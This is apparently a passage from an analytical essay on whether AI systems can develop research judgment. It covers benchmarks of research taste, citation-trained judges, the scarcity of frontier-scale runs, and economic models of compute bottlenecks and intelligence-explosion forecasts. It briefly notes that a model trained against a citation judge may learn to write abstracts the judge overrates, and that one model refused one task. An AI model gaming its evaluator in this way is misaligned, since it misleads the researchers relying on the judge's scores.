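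The comparison is strict in one respect, because it sets a model's average attempt against the best human attempt. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but its multiplier barely changes if everyone is scored on the other seven. Results on individual tasks often differ by orders of magnitude, and there are only eight tasks, so the team is more confident in the trend than in any one model's figure.

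More thinking seems to replace some experiments, and even a modest saving would be valuable when each experiment costs millions. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier was 0.58 at low reasoning effort, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. The team then made the model generate at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. This raised the multiplier by another 38%, though the increase could be due to chance. In these attempts, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction and the conditions for stopping early before it ran an experiment. Wang's team had found that extra reasoning helped much less than extra records when a model only had to predict results.

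Models were less careful than the strongest experts about chance variation. In the transcripts that the team reviewed, the experts behind the strongest human attempts first measured how much results varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually made a single change.

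Testing many changes once each and picking the one with the best score can mislead a researcher. Suppose a researcher tests 20 changes that have no effect, and chance makes the scores vary with standard deviation σ. The best of the 20 will look, on average, about 1.9σ better than it really is. A researcher who can repeat the winning run will usually discover this. At frontier scale, the first full test of a change may be the final training run, so the researcher must already have learned from smaller runs how much scores vary by chance.

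All of these results depend on a clear score. In four of the tasks, the team also tested a version that withheld the scoring method and the validation data, so the models had to devise their own measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never attempted the harder version, so their results might have fallen too. Opus 5.0 often built its own tests from public data similar to what it guessed the hidden data to be. Opus 4.5 mostly used part of its training data, which often predicted the real score poorly. A developer planning a large run has a similar problem, because it chooses the design using small-run scores that may not match what it wants from the large model.

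No model invented a method. The team had Fable 5.0 classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and all of them used, combined or modified known techniques. It also found nothing new in about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. But the experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the result may reflect the projects' 40-hour length more than the models' ability. Either way, *TasteVal* provides no evidence about how well models judge an untried idea whose benefit might appear only at large scale.

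Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that a single H100 is far below the scale of frontier development and that their tasks are unusually easy to score. An attempt at one of their tasks uses less chip time than the average experiment in Wang's records.

The tasks also don't force a researcher to extrapolate to runs too large to repeat. Training the final model in the sample task takes only about 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. Even if such a small model uses the chip inefficiently, a researcher could train it dozens of times within the budget, whereas someone planning a frontier-scale run can't repeat the final run. Opus 5.5's multiplier therefore shows that it learns efficiently when it can experiment at the scale of the final run.

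The authors also stress another limit, which is that they give the researcher a problem instead of asking the researcher to choose one. Choosing which problem is worth solving is a large part of research judgment, and that skill may be improving more slowly than the one they measure.

### Citations in place of outcomes

Researchers have looked for other sources of feedback on problem choice, because an experiment's result doesn't show whether the experiment was worth running. Citations are the most plentiful source. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published through 2024. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, and one had clearly more citations than the other. A language model was trained with reinforcement learning to predict, from the titles and abstracts, which paper had more citations.

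Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model without this training. The scoring also required the model to give the same answer when the papers swapped places. The improvement carried over to papers from 2025, which came out after the training data, with accuracy rising from 71.7% to 83.1%.

Tong and colleagues then used this judge to train a second model to propose follow-up ideas. The second model wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The drift that Lin's team measured could recur here, because the second model may learn to write abstracts that the judge overrates. Correcting the judge would be slow, since someone would have to carry out the ideas, publish the results and wait for citations.

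Citations measure how much other researchers used a paper, not whether its method works in a large run. Kaplan's scaling laws were among the most influential results of 2020, but their recommended model sizes were wrong. A judge trained on citations would be right to predict the paper's influence, even though a developer who followed the paper would waste compute. Most researchers who cite a method have tried it only on small models, if at all, and companies publish little about what worked in their largest runs.

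An abstract also usually reports the results, which someone deciding whether to run an experiment doesn't have yet. Success at ranking finished papers doesn't show that the model could have picked the better project beforehand, or that either method would still help at a thousand times the compute.

### Expert opinion in place of outcomes

Experts can judge a proposal before the experiment starts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. For each of the 92 proposal pairs in the final test, one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the two proposals at least two points apart.

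Judgments by other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other 18 were close enough to 50% that they may have been guessing. Fable 5's result is weak evidence of ability, because if all 19 models had preferences unrelated to the experts', the best would still score about 60% on 92 pairs by luck. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests that it has some real ability.

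The experts' opinions were noisy. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After the discussions, agreement on strongly held preferences was 68%. Some disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but in 23% of cases the researchers had different expectations about facts that only an experiment can settle, such as how well a technique would generalise.

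A company could still collect such preferences in large numbers. The ratings and discussions took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour per pair in the test. At the $119 an hour that *TasteVal* uses for its experts, 10,000 pairs would cost about $1.2 million, far less than a single frontier-scale run.

Models may learn the wrong thing from researchers' preferences, though. Baig and colleagues put examples of these preferences in the prompt, which helped some models and not others. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tends to like. The study used the preferences only for testing and as examples, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn better judgment by training on far more of them.

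It also doesn't show whether the experts were right, because nobody ran the competing proposals to compare their results. The proposals were modelled on four-month projects with a compute budget of $15,000 a month, so they give no evidence of anyone's judgment about frontier-scale runs. Experts who have worked on several such runs could teach a model things that no public record contains, but they learned those things from the same few outcomes and could also pass on their mistakes.

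## Whether AI systems would face the same scarcity as human researchers

A company's AI systems would have to learn about frontier-scale runs from the same few outcomes as its staff. A thousand copies of a system could read every log from last year's largest run in an afternoon, but they would still have only one such run to study, because compute limits the number of runs. Extra copies may even slightly reduce what there is to learn from, since they use chips that the company could have used for experiments.

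### What people and AI systems get out of a large run

An AI system could learn more from each run than people do. A large run leaves behind the loss at every step, many saved versions of the model and a great many test results. One person will never go through all of this, but a system could. Years later, it could also test the saved models to find out when an ability that nobody had thought of at the time first appeared. People forget, and when they change jobs the company loses much of what they knew. But even a system that read the logs perfectly couldn't tell how a run with dozens of changes would have gone without one of them.

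People seem to need fewer examples than AI systems do. The essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions. The gap is 50,000-fold at 10 trillion tokens and a millionfold at 200 trillion.

Larger models learn more from each token, but the essay argues that size can't close the gap. Under Hoffmann's scaling law, if both exponents are 0.3 and a team splits its compute optimally, limited size and limited data add equally to the loss. An infinitely large model would have no loss from limited size, so the loss from limited data could double without raising the total. The team could then cut its data by a factor of 2<sup>1/0.3</sup> ≈ 10, which is the most that any increase in size could save.

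The essay points out that inefficient learning often doesn't matter commercially, because a developer trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions. That works for skills such as programming, where a developer can buy or generate as many examples as it needs, but no developer can buy the results of a thousand frontier-scale training runs.

Still, the comparison probably exaggerates the disadvantage for research judgment, because it measures how much data a model needs to learn nearly everything it knows. A trained model can also learn from a few results in its prompt. In the study by Wang and colleagues, 34 records were enough to improve predictions about reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less experimental compute than the best human experts on the tasks in *TasteVal*, although neither result involved large runs.

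Secrecy makes the scarcity worse for everyone. Of the five largest known runs of 2025, xAI and OpenAI each did two and Anthropic did one. It takes about 37 outcomes to distinguish a judge who is right 70% of the time from one who is right half the time by guessing. A company that sees two outcomes a year would need more than 18 years using only its own runs. If the companies pooled their six or seven outcomes a year, they would need about six years.

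Rivals can copy some of a released model's abilities by training on its answers, but according to the essay, they can't recover its hyperparameters or training tricks that way. Researchers who change companies take some of that knowledge with them. A company is unlikely to let a competitor use an AI system that has studied the company's logs, so secrecy may restrict AI systems more than people.

### Whether AI systems could surpass people with the same large runs

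If people and AI systems see the same large runs, one might conclude that AI systems can match human judgment about such runs but can't go far beyond it. On this reasoning, the outcomes must contain enough information to reach the present human level, because people reached it using them, but no learner can extract information that isn't there.

The trouble with this argument is that a learner also brings expectations from small runs and from theory. Suppose these let a learner predict how much a design change will alter a large run's loss, with a typical error of τ. Each large run then gives a measurement of the same effect with a typical error of *s*, which is big because the run includes other changes as well. If the errors are independent and the learner combines everything in the best way, its typical error after *n* large runs is

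1 / √(1/τ² + *n*/*s*²).

The table compares four imaginary learners after two large runs, with *s* = 0.010.

| Learner | Error before any large run | Error after two |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 0.010 | 0.0058 |
| An AI system with the same expectations | 0.010 | 0.0058 |
| An AI system that predicts twice as well from small runs | 0.005 | 0.0041 |
| An AI system that learns a fifth as much from each large run | 0.010 | 0.0085 |

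If an AI system can use small runs to predict the results of large ones better than a human researcher can, it has an advantage before it sees any large runs. Equal scarcity would prevent this only if small runs and theory left both equally uncertain about large runs. Equal scarcity also doesn't guarantee that AI systems will catch up. A system that learns little from each outcome does worse than the researcher, unless people also teach it what they know.

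Differences in judgment among researchers suggest that the number of large runs isn't the main limit on judgment today. Researchers at the same company see mostly the same large runs, yet the practitioners Kokotajlo and Lifland asked guessed that progress would be about three times faster if everyone's research taste matched that of the best. Their guess was about research in general, but the differences may be smaller for decisions about the largest runs.

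People still make those decisions, at least at OpenAI. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI wrote that its staff choose the research priorities, pick which results to follow up and decide which systems to scale up. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher in mid-August was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. *TasteVal* cites OpenAI's account and one that Anthropic published the same month as evidence that AI already does a large amount of the research inside such companies.

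When there are more experiments per researcher, an AI system has more small-run outcomes to learn from, but it doesn't get practice at deciding what to scale up. A company could provide some of that practice at almost no cost by having its AI systems write down, before each large run, what they would have chosen and what they expect to happen. It could then compare their forecasts with those of its staff.

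### Ways to get more large outcomes

A company could split the budget for its next record run. If the budget is five times last year's record, the company could train five models that each match last year's largest. All five would be frontier-scale, but with exponents of 0.3 their reducible loss would be 27% higher than that of a single model trained on the whole budget. Using 80% of the budget for the main run and 10% for each of two test runs would raise the main model's reducible loss by only about 3%. If the total budget were $400 million, the estimated price of GPT-4.5, each test run would cost $40 million. If the test runs differed in a single design change, the company would have a clean comparison between two models, each trained with an eighth of the main run's compute.

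An AI system could also stop unpromising runs early. Suppose it starts eight full-size runs and drops the worse half after an eighth of the full length, again after a quarter and again after a half. Only one run finishes, and the total compute equals 2.5 full runs instead of eight. But some designs start slowly and finish well. The ranking of optimizers can change near the end of a run, and problems such as repeated data also build up late. The system would never see how the seven abandoned runs would have ended, so it couldn't discover that it had been dropping the wrong ones.

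Branching from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) produces several complete outcomes with less compute than separate full runs. A company could train a model for 90% of the planned run, save it, and finish it in five different ways. That takes 1.4 times the compute of one run. Because the five models share most of their training, the differences between them come from the final stage and from chance. Branching works well for testing the last part of the data mixture, the final fall in the learning rate, or different kinds of reinforcement learning. It is useless for comparing architectures, because the company has to choose one before training starts. The five outcomes also provide little more evidence than one would about whether the first 90% of training was a good idea.

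The cheapest way to get results from fairly large training runs is to repeat the scales of earlier years with today's methods. If the compute of the largest runs grows fivefold a year, a run at the scale of two years ago uses one twenty-fifth as much compute as today's largest, so a company could do 25 runs at $16 million each for the price of one $400 million run. GPT-4's run used about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Grok 4's. By the earlier calculation, detecting an improvement as large as the chance variation between runs takes about 34 runs, which at GPT-4's scale would use only about 1.4 times the compute of Grok 4's run.

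A company could afford repeated training runs without giving up its main run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so spending the same amount on repeated runs would have taken about a ninth of the rest.

These runs would also show an AI system how the benefit of a design change varies with scale. The system could use runs 25 times smaller still, which cost about $640,000 each, to predict the results at a twenty-fifth of the record, then compare its predictions with the actual results. Testing 25 design changes would give it 25 such corrections. To apply what it learned to the next record run, it would have to assume that benefits change over the last factor of 25 in much the same way as over the previous factor of 25.

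### What depends on the last factor of 25

Few choices between designs should depend on it. In the earlier example, two scaling laws were indistinguishable up to 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and differed by 0.10 at 10<sup>25</sup>. They already differ by 0.08 at 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, a twenty-fifth of the larger amount, so a team that had done a run of that smaller size with each design would know which to choose.

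The benefit of a design change can still shift, but usually not by much. The imaginary change whose gain shrank with scale would lose about 9% of its gain over a 25-fold increase in scale. If a team measured a gain of 1.2 at the smaller scale, it could expect about 1.09 at the larger one and adopt the change safely. If it measured 1.05, the gain would fall to about 0.95, and the change would do harm. Only changes that are close to breaking even need the largest test, and a wrong choice about those does the least harm.

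A design whose advantage depends very strongly on scale could mislead a team more. The transformer's gain over the LSTM grew as *C*<sup>0.28</sup>, or by a factor of about 2.5 from a twenty-fifth of the record to the record itself. A new design with the same growth could need 2.5 times as much compute as its rival at the bottom of that range and the same amount at the top. A team that looked only at the smaller runs would reject it, though measurements at several sizes would show its disadvantage shrinking.

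Capabilities are a bigger worry. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, while PaLM, trained with eight times the compute, beat chance. A company whose largest test run used a twenty-fifth of the record compute could easily miss an ability that appears between those two scales, including a dangerous one. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning when only the larger model ever gets a task right.

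Some problems come from the size of the cluster. If each chip fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a cluster of 8,000 chips has about four failures a day, and one of 200,000 has 96. Software that recovers well enough from four failures a day may not handle 96. A company can test the software on the whole cluster for a few days, which costs much less than a complete run.

To decide whether to do the record run at all, the company has to judge whether the last factor of 25 in compute will produce a model that is worth the money. GPT-4.5 suggests that this is hard even for a very experienced company.

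### Whether better thinking can replace large experiments

Another way around the scarcity would be to need fewer large experiments in the first place. A system with excellent judgment might choose experiments so well, or reason so accurately from small ones, that it rarely had to test anything at full size. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, a formula for how much output a given combination of inputs yields. For AI research, a common choice is

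*F*(*K*, *L*) = [γ*K*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − γ)*L*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>,

where *K* is research compute, *L* is cognitive labour (the thinking done by people and AI systems) and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The formula assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input the company uses, which is why economists call it a production function with constant elasticity of substitution.

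The table shows how much research effort *F* rises if thinking increases while compute stays fixed, with the two inputs weighted equally.

| σ | 10 times the thinking | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | 320,000 | none |

When σ is below 1, thinking and compute are complements, and the amount of compute limits research effort no matter how much thinking is added. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of compute.

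Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year and include estimates of the number of employees, average wages, the price of compute and the amount of research compute. They then looked at how research compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

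The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58. Compute prices had fallen sharply relative to wages, and the companies had responded by using far more compute per employee. By this estimate, thinking and compute are good substitutes.

That version treats a unit of compute as equally useful whatever the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu suspected that research needs some experiments close to frontier scale, which take more compute every year. In a second version, they replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run,

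*E* = *x* · *K*<sub>res</sub> / *K*<sub>train</sub>,

where *K*<sub>res</sub> is research compute and *K*<sub>train</sub> is training compute. If the two are equal, the company can afford one experiment at full size. The factor *x* allows for what researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of the size is just as informative, *x* is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand useful experiments.

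With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, and extra thinking without extra near-frontier experiments achieves nothing. The result reversed because near-frontier experiments had become much more expensive relative to wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper, and the companies hadn't replaced experiments with researchers, as they would have if the two were substitutes.

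The difference between the two estimates matters enormously for forecasts of rapid AI progress. Whitfill and Wu describe the growth of algorithm quality, *A*, as

d*A*/d*t* = θ*A*<sup>φ</sup>*F*<sup>λ</sup>,

where θ is a constant, φ sets whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve, and λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. They then ask when progress would accelerate without limit if AI systems could do all the thinking but the supply of chips were fixed. If σ is above 1, it is enough that φ + λ > 1, which they think is possible. If σ is below 1, φ alone has to exceed 1. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off the explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

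### How much the estimates can bear

Whitfill and Wu say it isn't obvious which version is right, and they acknowledge that their data are rough. The research compute estimates are the weakest, because they took the ratio in a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied it to every company in every year.

This makes the near-frontier estimate especially doubtful. If research compute is always a third of training compute, then *E* is always *x*/3, so the study assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, as an explanation and as part of the quantity to explain. The second version accounts for 98% of the variation in the data, but much of that fit comes from this overlap.

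The overlap also weakens the main argument in its favour. Whitfill and Wu argue that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ. But training compute is already part of the quantity being explained, so adding it would probably change the estimate even then.

The high estimate is fragile too. It drops to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 implies complements rather than substitutes. The near-frontier estimates stay close to or below zero in every test, perhaps because they share the same flaw.

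Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They add that it is unclear whether the need for experimental compute rises with training compute, the assumption that separates the two versions. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human thinking in research, but not when a shortage of experimental compute would hold progress back.

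The factor *x* is the part of this model that matters most for research judgment. Whitfill and Wu treat it as fixed, and a fixed *x* has no effect on σ or on the conditions for an explosion. But someone better at working out what small runs imply for large ones has a higher *x*. If AI systems could learn as much from a run at a ten-thousandth of frontier scale as people learn from one at a thousandth, a company could run ten times as many useful experiments with the same chips. Better algorithms can't do this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the frontier run by the same factor. Even if near-frontier experiments and thinking are perfect complements, better judgment could still speed up research by raising *x*. But the studies in earlier sections give little reason to expect *x* to rise without limit. Zhang's trained predictor, for example, lost much of its advantage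 over a simple formula within a tenfold increase in compute.

### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

An earlier report by Tom Davidson and Eth argued that AI research could accelerate without new chips. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson addressed the objection that limited compute would prevent this. Critics at Epoch AI had cited a study of American manufacturing that estimated the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital at 0.7. With equal weights on the two inputs, that estimate would limit AI progress to about six times its present speed, however many brilliant AI researchers a company had. Davidson had heard that estimates for other parts of the economy imply limits of between 2 and about 100 times the present speed.

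He doubts that any of these numbers apply to AI research. In the studies behind them, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's informal survey gives some idea of how much researcher quality matters. Its median answer was that AI progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best.

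A factory that suddenly gets more workers can't use them well at first, but it can reorganise over the years, so estimates of σ are higher over longer periods. Davidson suggests that AI systems could reorganise research within days or weeks. This is plausible for the design of experiments, but reorganising would not shorten a 100-day training run.

His answer about near-frontier experiments is the most relevant to the scarcity of large runs. He first suggests that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use smaller and smaller fractions of a company's compute. He then argues that past progress is evidence against the objection. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell significantly over the past ten years. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should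 have slowed, and he says it didn't.

That is a strong argument against σ being close to zero, because with perfect complements no amount of hiring could have made up for the missing experiments. The argument is weaker against a σ of 0.7 or 0.8, because companies hired quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Researchers may also have raised *x* during those years by learning to use scaling laws. If so, the number of useful experiments fell less than Davidson's argument assumes, and better judgment has already replaced some large experiments. But if Davidson is right that near-frontier experiments became rarer, Whitfill and Wu are wrong to assume that their number stayed constant, and their estimate may be wrong too.

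Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in themselves. With unlimited thinking, a company could improve every part of its software, design far better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop them as soon as the result was clear. He can't believe that all this would speed up progress less than tenfold, and he doubts ceilings below 30 too. This is an intuition, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Finally, he argues that AI developers can make progress in several ways, some of which need few large experiments, such as improving the software around an existing model, and that a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to impose a low ceiling.

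Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. He thinks compute would then matter little at first and a great deal later. The earlier table is broadly consistent with this, although the early difference between the two values of σ isn't trivial. With a thousand times the thinking, research effort is 10 times higher at σ = 0.83 and 32 times higher at σ = 1. With a million times the thinking, the figures are 24 and 1,000. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone will multiply effective training compute by 100,000 or more in under a year.

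### How to measure the trade-off

The most direct test would be an experiment inside a company. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. That would be expensive, so they propose two substitutes. The company could use AI systems instead of people as the labour, or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

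The survey would distinguish only extreme cases. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 40% if σ is 0.83, by 41% if it is 1 and by 47% if it is 2.58. No manager could tell these apart, though they imply very different futures. If σ were 0.1, the increase would be only 8%, so the survey could show whether the inputs were close to perfect complements. To learn more, a company would have to vary the ratio of thinking to compute by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which is feasible with AI systems but not with people.

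OpenAI may already be running something like this experiment unintentionally. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. If the company published how its progress changed as AI systems did more of the work, economists would have a much wider range of data than Whitfill and Wu did. But the change wasn't random, so its effect would be hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened in those months.

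These designs would fully answer the question about large runs only if they measured progress at large scale. A team with abundant thinking and little compute might find many improvements that work in small runs. The company would then have to test a sample of them in much larger runs to see how many still worked, and only a few companies could do that near the frontier. Such a test would also give an estimate of *x*, because it would show how small an experiment can be before its results become unreliable for predicting larger runs.

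### Forecasts that use *TasteVal*

Jaffe and Sherburn, who created *TasteVal*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to show what would follow if the skill they measured carried over to frontier research. Since December 2025, the leading models' compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn substituted this rate for the roughly 8 points per doubling implied by Daniel Kokotajlo's settings.

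| Result of the model | With Kokotajlo's settings | With *TasteVal*'s rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that better research taste alone makes progress accelerate without limit | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts". The calculation assumes that the recent trend will continue and that skills *TasteVal* doesn't measure, such as choosing problems, will improve just as fast. The difference between the two rates is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for *TasteVal*'s rate (3.1 to 8.8 points) includes Kokotajlo's figure.

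*TasteVal* also applies its rate to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who had estimated that AI's contribution to its own improvement was still too weak to sustain an acceleration. With this rate and fully automated research, the acceleration becomes self-sustaining for most of the range of values that Cunningham's team considers likely. If a third of research spending still goes to people, the acceleration is self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. A company could easily exceed that limit, since experiments took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

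Both calculations depend on what Jaffe and Sherburn call rate transfer, the assumption that for each point on the capabilities index, the compute multiplier grows by the same proportion in frontier research as on *TasteVal*'s tasks. The multiplier itself can differ, so a model could be much worse at frontier research than at small tasks, provided that it improved at the same pace.

The scarcity of large runs is a reason to doubt this. Suppose that a fifth of a company's experimental compute goes to large runs that no amount of judgment can replace or shrink, while judgment cuts the compute needed for everything else by a factor of *m*. The overall multiplier is then

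1 / (0.2 + 0.8/*m*).

| Multiplier on small experiments | Overall multiplier |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.8 |
| 4.6 | 2.7 |
| 9.2 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 4.8 |

The first doubling of *m* raises the overall multiplier by 47% and the second by 30%, and the multiplier can never exceed 5. A model could keep improving on *TasteVal* at the same rate for years while its contribution to frontier research levelled off. The share of one fifth is invented. If better judgment also reduced the number of large runs a company needed, the share would shrink and the ceiling would rise.

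The assumption could also be wrong in the other direction. *TasteVal* gives each researcher one chip and lets them run one experiment at a time, while companies run many at once. Jaffe and Sherburn think models are probably improving faster at using many chips in parallel than at using one. If so, their figures would understate the pace of small-scale research. A company would then have more small experiments to learn from, but it couldn't run any more large ones.
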